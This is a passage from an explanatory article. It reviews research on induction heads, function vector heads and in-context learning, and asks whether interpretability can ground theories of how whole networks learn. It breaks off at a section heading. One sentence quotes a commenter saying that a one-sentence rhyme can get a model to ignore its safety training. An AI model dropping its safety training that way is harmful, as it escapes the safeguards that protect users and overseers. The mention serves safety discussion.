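# From circuits to a theory of learning: can mechanistic interpretability ground claims about whole neural networks?

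## What would it mean for circuits to explain how a model learns?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers take trained neural networks apart to find out how they compute their outputs. They look for small working parts, called circuits, and can write down the algorithms that the best understood ones carry out. Deep learning theorists mostly study networks as a whole. They ask how quickly a model's errors fall during training, how much a larger model gains over a smaller one, and why some abilities are missing for thousands of training steps and then appear within a few hundred. Whether findings about circuits can support claims about whole networks depends on what counts as an explanation of learning.

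### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are worthless. The loss measures how poor the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

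Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimisers refine this rule, but none of them specifies grammar, arithmetic or any internal part that the network should have. Any parts researchers later find inside the network came from repeating the update many thousands of times.

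To study that process, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments in training. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps. They had only 14 or 15 for each larger model, at intervals that doubled each time, and they warn that this makes the shape of the curves harder to judge. A change between two widely spaced checkpoints looks sudden even if it was gradual.

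Some theorists describe learning without following a path through the weights at all. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, and combine it with the training data to get a posterior, which tells them how probable each setting of the weights is afterwards:

p(w | data) ∝ prior(w) · exp(−n L(w))

With n = 1,000 training examples and equal priors, a setting of the weights whose average loss is 0.01 lower than another's is about 22,000 times as probable. But a wide region of fairly good weights can hold more total probability than a tiny region of slightly better ones, because the total also depends on the region's volume. Gradient descent is not designed to sample weights from this posterior distribution, so applying a result about the posterior to a real training run requires a further argument.

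### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. The running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head computes a query at one position and keys at the earlier ones, and the closeness of the match determines how much it copies from each. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time, multiplying its list by a matrix, passing the results through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying again. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the content of the stream after ℓ layers as

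h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum over layers k = 1 … ℓ of [ Attn(k) + MLP(k) ]

where h(0) encodes the input token. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component contributed. The terms still depend on one another, since each component computes its output from what earlier ones wrote. There are also a lot of them: the largest model that Olsson and colleagues trained, with 13 billion weights, has 40 layers of 40 heads each.

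Components are not always the best units of meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts how early studies matched single neurons to visual concepts, and how researchers then moved to other units because networks can spread a representation over many neurons. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. The usual unit now is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which stay the same across inputs). Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour involving it. A popular explanation for why one neuron responds to several things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular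 directions. The survey treats this as a hypothesis, because neurons can come to respond to several things even when the network has enough dimensions for every feature.

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is built around an attention head called the induction head. With help from a head in an earlier layer, it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

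How does anyone know that a proposed circuit does the work? The basic test is ablation. The researcher removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average or with its value on some other input, and measures how far performance drops:

effect of S on input x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where S is the component or set of components and M is a score for the behaviour in question. If the behaviour suffers, the circuit is necessary for it. If the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Part of the trouble is redundancy, since other pathways can produce the same behaviour when one is missing.

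### Two levels of description

A microscopic description of a network is about its weights, features, circuits and heads, such as the induction head. A macroscopic description uses a few properties of the whole network, such as its loss, its accuracy on a kind of task, or how these change with scale.

The best-known macroscopic example is the scaling law, a simple formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. In its simplest form, the loss is (c/N)^α, where N is the number of weights and c and α are constants fitted to experiments. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 79% of the loss. The formula doesn't include heads or features, so an engineer can fit it to small models and use it to plan a large one without examining the internals of any of them.

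Early in the training of their language models, Olsson and colleagues saw an abrupt change in in-context learning, which is a model's use of information in its prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. Induction heads appeared in the same period. The researchers call the change a "potential bridge between the microscopic domain of interpretability and the macroscopic domain", which includes scaling laws and the study of how training unfolds. The idea rests on an analogy with gases. Thermodynamics relates pressure, volume and temperature without following individual molecules, much as scaling laws relate loss, data and computing power. Olsson and colleagues describe the study of circuits as vaguely like the study of single particles. For gases, statistical physics connects the behavior of particles to thermodynamics.

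Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, which connects the two levels of description. An event that appears at the same time in a neural network's circuits and in the network as a whole gives researchers a place to look for a similar calculation, but doesn't provide one.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that a quantitative, macroscopic theory of how neural networks train is starting to take shape. The paper calls this theory learning mechanics and sets out a programme for developing it. The name comes from an analogy with mechanics, where forces move an object through space until it settles at a minimum of its potential energy. Gradients similarly move a model through the space of possible weights until it settles at a minimum of the loss.

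They are optimistic partly because researchers know the architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. Physicists usually have to infer their equations of motion from observation, whereas here the equation is in the training code. But billions of weights affect one another, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data. Simon and colleagues think there are regularities beneath this complexity, and they cite several kinds of evidence. The training of some simplified networks can be solved exactly. For example, networks without nonlinear functions, given suitable starting weights, learn the strongest patterns in the data first, then weaker ones in order of strength. Other evidence comes from imaginary networks of infinite width, whose equations are simpler, from empirical rules such as scaling laws, and from similarities between networks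 that different people trained on different data.

They also say a finished theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Several of these aims bear directly on circuits. "Fundamental" means that a theorist may temporarily assume something about the trained weights but must eventually derive it from the training process. "Comprehensive" means covering the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, while leaving out most of the detail, as a map does. A theory that covers internal representations has to address features and circuits at some point, if the representations consist of them. "Humble" means stating where the theory stops working.

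In the paper, Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology, learning mechanics to physics, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to a kind of psychology. They write that interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science", one that relies more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical laws. They find this natural because meaning is hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels. They think learning mechanics could explain how circuits develop and test assumptions that circuit research takes for granted, such as that features are directions and that circuits sit in particular places. Interpretability would in turn give theorists real phenomena to explain, where they have often relied on highly simplified data.

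This is a plan, and many people doubt it. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on an online forum, notes that pessimism about deep learning theory is widespread among people who build AI systems and academics, including some who used to work on theory. Simon and colleagues concede that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponent in a realistic scaling law from the data and the architecture. The division into physics and biology is also less tidy than it sounds. The forum essay *Interpretability through two lenses* draws much the same contrast, and a commenter there objected that some biologists use the formal tools of statistical physics, while physicists spend much of their time on sudden and irregular behaviour. The labels describe two styles of work, but they do not establish that laws from one can be derived from facts from the other.

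### Three ways to connect circuits and learning

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a circuit explains a particular change in the whole model. For example, a researcher might attribute a sharp improvement in an ability between two checkpoints to a circuit that formed between them. Timing alone cannot establish this, because much else changes early in training. Ablating the finished model is not enough either. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head shows that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. To settle that, researchers have to hasten, delay or prevent the circuit's formation and see whether the ability's development changes too. Even if it does, this would not explain why the circuit formed.

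To explain why a circuit forms, a theorist starts with the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and derives that the circuit will appear and roughly when. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize most interpretability research for not attempting this. It usually describes what a single model computes, often at a single checkpoint, but not why the model came to compute it. In one of their examples, researchers studying image classifiers found some neurons that respond to just one class of picture and took them for promising units of explanation. Later experiments found that these neurons harmed performance, and further work traced them to an early stage of training, from which they were left over. Someone who examined only the finished network could have described the neurons accurately and still misjudged their importance.

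Such a theory must also define what counts as the same circuit in two networks. Biderman and colleagues cite work that followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the general mechanism stayed the same while the neurons involved kept changing. A theory might therefore predict that some group of neurons will do a given job, but we shouldn't expect it to predict which ones.

The most ambitious claim is that many circuits together produce a law for the whole network. Chris Olah, who helped found circuit research and co-wrote the induction-heads paper, sketches how this might work in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an essay he describes as extremely speculative. He imagines a large stock of circuits that recur from model to model, each of which lowers the loss by some amount. In his account, larger models have room for more circuits, and the combined reductions make up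 the scaling law. Simple circuits may also serve as stepping stones to complicated ones. A researcher would then need to know which circuits depend on which others, how much of the network's capacity each takes up, and how much each reduces the loss. These requirements are demanding because the law depends on the entire population of circuits, and a thorough explanation of one circuit, including its origin, gives little idea of how many others there are or how much they contribute.

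Olsson and colleagues write that if networks can be understood in terms of circuits, there almost has to be some way to understand learning as circuits changing. This must be right in a weak sense, since a complete list of the circuits at every checkpoint would be a record of learning. But that list might be nearly as long as the list of weights, and a useful theory needs far fewer variables. The existence of circuits doesn't guarantee that such a small set of variables exists, or that those variables would be circuits if it did.

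Researchers can find macroscopic laws before they have a microscopic theory. As Olah notes, people studied heredity before anyone knew about DNA. A microscopic theory can add knowledge of where the macroscopic law breaks down. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting that requires some knowledge of molecules. So a good test of circuit research would be whether it can predict an exception to a scaling law before anyone has measured it.

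Biderman and colleagues propose a more general scale of progress. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, then to redirect a run that is going wrong, and finally to design training so that it reliably produces the property they want. They also caution that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without understanding what was happening during training. This caution applies to all three of the claims above.

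### What the claims are about

Some claims about whole networks describe how fast the loss falls, where it ends up, and how both depend on scale. These claims are the easiest to state precisely, and scaling laws already predict these quantities fairly well. A circuit-based account would therefore have to explain the form of the scaling law or its exponent to add anything.

Claims about abilities are harder to establish, because the choice of measure can create or hide an abrupt change. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 80% to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from about 11% to about 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in ability came from such all-or-nothing scores. Barez and colleagues accept this for some cases but not all, because other researchers have seen sharp changes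 in smooth measures and in internal representations. It is therefore worth checking that a jump persists under a smoother score before looking for the circuit behind it.

The claims that matter most for safety are about how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Olah gives the example of wanting to know that a model will never lie. That guarantee would have to cover the worst case over inputs nobody has tried, whereas machine learning normally measures average behaviour over a known range of inputs. Learning mechanics, as Simon and colleagues present it, deliberately favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a single number averaged over millions of weights will not reflect that.

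Circuits look better suited to the job than behavioural tests, which can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues therefore list guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed. Yet researchers often define the behaviour they are studying by a set of example prompts, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those same prompts. That validates the circuit only where the behaviour had already been observed. Biderman and colleagues ask for a stricter test, on altered inputs that leave the supposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. They point to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models did well on standard datasets by relying on superficial patterns of sentence structure, and failed once researchers wrote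 examples in which the patterns gave the wrong answer.

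## Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Induction heads are the best-known circuit that researchers have tied to a change in a whole model. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might carry out most of the in-context learning in large language models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later experiments support part of the proposal, though how much they support depends mainly on what one counts as in-context learning.

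### The two-head circuit

Suppose a model has read the tokens

Ada · Lovelace · wrote · to · Ada

and must predict the next one. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes a copy of that earlier token's identity into the residual stream. The numbers at "Lovelace" now encode two facts: the token here is "Lovelace", and the token before it was "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second "Ada", and its keys from the information about preceding tokens. The query matches the key at "Lovelace", so the head attends there. It then copies the identity of the token at that position, which makes "Lovelace" more probable as the next token.

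The match doesn't depend on what the copied token is, so the rule works even for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training. The rule normally needs two layers, because in a one-layer model no earlier layer has moved information between positions, so the key at "Lovelace" can't contain anything about "Ada".

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of this account in two-layer models without MLPs. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, 99% remained. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches preserved about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook algorithm therefore describes the induction head well but incompletely. Olsson and colleagues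 also saw signs that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces the same behaviour through a different mechanism that uses token positions.

Partly because the wiring is hard to read in large models, they define induction heads by behaviour. On a random sequence of tokens that repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it must make that token more probable (copying). Random tokens rule out lucky guesses from familiar phrases. If the sequence has s tokens and then starts again, a common form of the prefix-matching score is

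prefix-matching score = average over i of A(s + i → i + 1)

where A(s + i → i + 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives, at the second occurrence of token i, to the token just after the first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores close to 0.

### An abrupt change early in training

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts tokens late and early in a text. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. It is negative when context helps, so later researchers often reverse the sign and call the result the token-loss difference:

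token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, a stretch of unusually steep improvement. The bump is surprising because the loss averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it. One-layer models developed no induction heads and had no bump.

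The changes in the models' predictions for individual tokens matched what induction heads would produce. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This coincidence, across dozens of models, is the first of the paper's six arguments, but Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. One is that a model might learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. A smaller worry is that the learning rate in the small models was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of their abrupt change at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

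Olsson and colleagues also call it plausible that one-layer models follow different scaling laws from deeper ones because they lack induction heads. If they are right, a circuit would explain an exception to a macroscopic law, though other researchers had already measured that exception.

### Moving the change and removing the heads

For their second argument, they altered the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In these "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

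new key(j) = a · key(j) + (1 − a) · key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of a, between 0 and 1. The key at "Lovelace" now contains information about "Ada" without an earlier head putting it there, so an induction head needs only one layer. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper ones might show it sooner. Both predictions came true. However, the researchers report results for these models only at one and two layers, and smearing gives every head information about the previous token, so it could also have helped other mechanisms form sooner.

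The third argument comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in small models. In models with no MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. The output of such a model is nearly a sum of what its heads contribute, so the effect of removing one is easy to interpret. MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads, which makes the effect harder to interpret. The ablations did not include the large models, where they would have required much more computation.

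The evidence on large models is weaker. The fourth argument rests on a handful of heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also do something more abstract. One of them, given a sentence in English, French and German, attends to the earlier translation of the word that comes next, even where the word order differs. Another sorts lines such as "blue pear" and "March fish" by whether they pair a colour or a month with a fruit or an animal, and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The fifth argument is that the known circuit could produce this abstract behaviour if it compared meanings instead of exact tokens. The sixth is that small and large models look alike on all the measurements, so the simplest assumption is that they share a mechanism.

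Some evidence now suggests that models use different heads to copy exact wording and to copy meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words and are mainly responsible for word-by-word translation. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The translating head that Olsson and colleagues found scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, so it may have been a concept-level head.

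Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, medium and causal for small models with them, and medium and correlational for large models. They add that the claim is safer for the moment of the abrupt change than for the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over while the in-context learning score stays flat.

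### Function vector heads

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a task and then a new case. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Two groups of researchers found that certain attention heads output a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. When they added this vector to a model's activations, the model did the task without any examples.

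Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find them, they first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer taught the task, and put the head's average output back in:

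function vector score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to its task average) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A head scores highly if its output alone helps to restore the lost task.

In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores are correlated, and function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads. Someone who ablates the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors, and may mistakenly attribute their effect to induction.

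Removing either induction heads or function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy, and removing function vector heads reduced it more. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment but spared any induction head that was also among the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads that were not top induction heads still reduced it substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either group had about the same effect, which may partly explain why earlier work on small models reached a different conclusion.

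The results were different for the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads lowered it more than removing function vector heads did, although this gap narrowed with size. In models below 160 million weights, neither ablation had much more effect than a random one. This is in tension with the strong 2022 results in small models, but those came from different architectures and a different ablation method.

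*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in three newly trained models with a reference size of 3 billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer, one began shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and one ran its activations through a block of layers twice. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. For both measures, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. The balance between the mechanisms therefore depends on architecture as well as size.

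### Why the two measures disagree

Kapl and colleagues also measured how much removing each type of head raised the loss at each position in the text. For function vector heads, the rise was roughly constant after the early tokens. For induction heads, it kept growing with position, as one would expect if longer texts contain more to copy. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so a constant rise cancels out and the measure can miss a mechanism that helps throughout the text. In the ordinary transformer, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for late tokens.

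Olsson and colleagues had noticed other oddities in their score. After the abrupt change, it was about 0.4 for every model, from a two-layer network to one with 13 billion weights. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, long before the 50th. Removing most heads other than induction heads improved the score, probably because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more for context to contribute. The score therefore measures something real about the use of context, but it is a poor guide to how well a model learns a task from examples.

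### How one kind of head turns into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, each trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no function vector head became an induction head.

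They offer two explanations. Induction might be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that makes a better one easier to learn and then gives way to it, but this doesn't cover the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Or these heads might do both jobs, so that their induction scores fall as their attention divides among more tasks, but this has trouble explaining why removing function vector heads with little induction ability hurts performance so much. The line between the two groups of heads may also be blurry. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment on patterns such as ABA, which involve heads that match abstract patterns instead of particular tokens. Adding a function vector to the 2-billion-weight model Gemma 2 raised its accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86% with no examples. With the pattern-matching heads disabled, accuracy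 with the vector was 65%, so part of the vector's effect ran through a form of induction.

Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to test the stepping-stone idea. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. While training a model with a billion weights, they excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, about 32% of the tokens. The model could still read the repeated text but was not directly trained to copy it. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Only one head ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and its score rose gradually.

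The altered model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks meant to require more than copying from the prompt, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. The normal model got some answers right by copying them, because they happened to appear among the examples. When the researchers excluded such prompts, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Both models began to improve at about the same time, and function vector heads formed and mattered in the altered model too. However, the altered model's token-loss difference got worse during training. In the normal model this measure jumped as usual, but the jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict.

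This is strong evidence that the abrupt rise in the original score comes mostly from copying. It is weaker evidence against the stepping-stone idea, because some prefix matching remained in the altered model and might have been enough. However, six of that model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads made the matching token less likely. Accuracy was also low overall, at around 5% for translation, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further pairs and a larger model showed similar trends. Further evidence against the idea comes from the opposite intervention. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, strengthened induction heads by adding text for the model to copy and saw no consistent gain in few-shot learning.

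The 2022 claim is best supported for repeated text. Induction heads are the main reason models abruptly get better at predicting it, and this improvement is large enough to show in the overall loss. Induction heads also matter for few-shot tasks whose answers are in the prompt. The broader claim, that they carry out most in-context learning in large models, looks wrong if in-context learning means learning a new task from examples.

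### What timing, ablation and a shifted onset can establish

Researchers found the right circuit for the bump in the loss by noticing that the two appeared together, but the same reasoning would have misled them about few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy also starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, yet Şahin and colleagues found that it rises on a similar schedule when copying is suppressed. Induction heads and few-shot learning could both depend on something else that models learn in this period, such as the general ability to combine layers, which Olsson and colleagues suggested.

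The result of an ablation can reverse if researchers change the score or spare the heads that have two roles. The result also depends on the checkpoint, because the heads change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active weights and found that the induction heads present when the circuit formed overlapped by only about a third with those at the end. By then, some of the early heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, and removing them no longer did much harm. Others attended to earlier copies of the current token, and removing those still harmed the model's performance. Ablating a finished model's induction heads therefore partly tests different heads from the ones that formed during the abrupt change.

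Interventions during training give more direct evidence about cause and effect. The smeared-key experiment shows that making induction heads easier to build is enough to make the jump in the token-loss difference happen earlier. Şahin and colleagues show that few-shot learning can develop without that jump. Both interventions affect the rest of the network, so neither isolates the circuit completely. They also don't explain why, without intervention, the heads appear after a few billion tokens.

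## Can the moment when a circuit forms be predicted?

A full explanation of induction heads would include when they form. Some theorists simplify the network until they can solve its training on paper, then derive the time from the solution. Other researchers train many models on real text and fit a formula to the results. The findings from the two approaches seem to conflict on whether longer texts make induction heads form later or earlier.

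### From single tokens to pairs

Much of the theory builds on a small task from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024). The task uses sequences generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. These probabilities kept changing during training, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence it was given.

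The models began by treating all symbols as equally likely. Next they predicted from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence (single-token statistics). Then they switched abruptly to predicting from what had followed the current symbol earlier on (token-pair statistics), which requires an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the simpler strategies delay the better one. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in language models, where early checkpoints predict from token frequencies and predict no better when the same pair has occurred earlier. A theory of timing therefore has to explain how long a model stays at the single-token stage and what ends that stage.

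### A derivation from symmetry

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives how long an induction head takes to form on a recall task. Each sequence lists N items, each followed by its label, then repeats one of the items, and the model must output that item's label. Items, labels and position markers are lists of D random numbers, drawn afresh each time.

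The network has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, and a linear output layer. It merges the query and key matrices into one and drops the value matrices. It also concatenates each layer's output with the residual stream instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never overlap. The network has 28D² weights in total, or 28,672 when D is 32.

They make three assumptions about training:

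- All weights start at exactly zero.
- Every gradient is an average over all possible data (the population loss), so there is no noise from the choice of batch.
- The data are isotropic, meaning that no direction is special. Rotating all the items and labels together, or all the position markers, leaves the data distribution unchanged.

Under these assumptions the weights never leave a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the values of N and D. To see why, let G be the average gradient for a block of weights that compares items with items. Rotating all the items and labels by R doesn't change the data distribution, so it can't change G. But the network's equations show that the same rotation turns G into R G Rᵀ. Hence

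G = R G Rᵀ for every rotation or reflection R

and only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this. The whole block of D² weights moves as a single number. A block that compares items with positions must stay at zero, because reversing the sign of every position marker while leaving the items alone would require G = −G. Blocks that compare positions with positions can hold two numbers, because a fixed rule links each item's marker to its label's. The total is 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. Zero weights have this structure and each update preserves it, so the network keeps it throughout training.

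When Muşat and colleagues trained the network, three of the 19 numbers became much larger than the rest. One, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. Another, β, makes the final item attend to the label that attended to a matching item. The third, γ, sends that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. When only these three were trained, the loss curve was almost the same, but the loss fell slightly faster. The evidence that three numbers are enough is experimental, while a theorem shows that training is confined to the 19.

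### Why the time grows with the square of the length

The proof about timing needs more assumptions. Only α, β and γ can change, all the input vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Training also proceeds continuously instead of in steps. The loss then depends on just four quantities:

L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1

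s = exp( β e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2) )

Here s is the weight that the final item's attention gives the correct label relative to any other position. At the start s is 1, so the correct label gets only 1/(2N) of the attention.

γ grows first. Even before the attention layers have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the sequence. That average contains a little of the right label, so passing it to the output lowers the loss slightly. The gradient on γ is about 1/N, and γ reaches one half after a time proportional to N. This is the counterpart of the single-token stage in the Markov-chain experiments.

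β comes next. Each label initially retrieves an even mixture of everything before it, and the last label's own item makes up about 1/(2N) of that mixture. This faint trace gives the second layer something to match. But the correct label also receives only about 1/(2N) of the second layer's attention, and the two small factors multiply, so the gradient on β is about 1/(2N²).

α comes last, because it grows at roughly β times the rate of β itself. It barely moves until β has grown, and from then on the two reinforce each other. Muşat and colleagues count the induction head as formed when all three numbers exceed one half, and they prove that the time this takes grows as N². Twice as many pairs take about four times as long.

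That threshold comes early in the process, when the head still works poorly. With 16 pairs and α at one half, the correct label gives its own item only about 5% of its first-layer attention. Their simulations confirmed the N² growth, but kept the assumptions of the proof and used an even lower threshold for α and β. They also trained a more standard two-layer attention-only transformer on eight pairs and found the same pattern in its weights. This supports their account of what the circuit is more than their account of when it forms.

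A year later, the same group relaxed some of the assumptions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) covers standard attention and a wider class of tasks, including some that chain several lookups. They prove that if a network's weights start on a certain low-dimensional surface, training keeps them there. Real networks start from random weights, so the result applies to them only if training also moves the weights towards the surface. They observed this in experiments but haven't proved it. They also found that when several circuits could solve a task, the starting weights determined which one formed.

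### A different task gives a different law

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to Markov chains, with ten possible symbols. They also used symmetry to reduce a two-layer transformer to a few numbers, two of which drive the change. One, δ, is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol. The other, again called β, is how strongly the second layer matches the current symbol against what the first layer retrieved.

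At the single-token stage both are near zero. A rough calculation suggests that neither helps without the other, and gives no reason for them to grow in the useful direction. A more careful one finds two weak biases that push them there. Averaged over random chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier, so it pays a little to attend to the previous symbol. And when one symbol often follows another, the text before it contains slightly more copies of that other symbol than usual, which gives the second layer a faint signal to match. The resulting growth rates are

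dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N)  and  dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N)

where N is now the number of symbols in the sequence, F and I are constants that depend on the chains, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like log N. The formation time is then proportional to N/log N if the model predicts only the last symbol, and to about 2N/(log N)² if it predicts every symbol, as language models do. To test the account, Gibson and colleagues removed the first bias by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it. The timing law held in a standard transformer trained with plain gradient descent, but not with more sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position.

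The delay grows much more slowly than N² because, in a long sequence drawn from ten symbols, the current symbol has already appeared many times, and the weak signals from those positions add up. In the recall task, by contrast, only one label is relevant, however long the sequence.

Gibson and colleagues also found that when they trained the network on fewer than about 94 different chains, it memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. Above that number, the formation time did not depend on the number of chains. Close to it, runs that differed only in their random seed either developed an induction head fairly early or did not develop one at all. They explain this as a race between two circuits, and when they slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the number of chains needed for the head to form roughly doubled.

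These derivations follow the weights through training, unlike the Bayesian theory of copying heads in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026).

### A formula from real training runs

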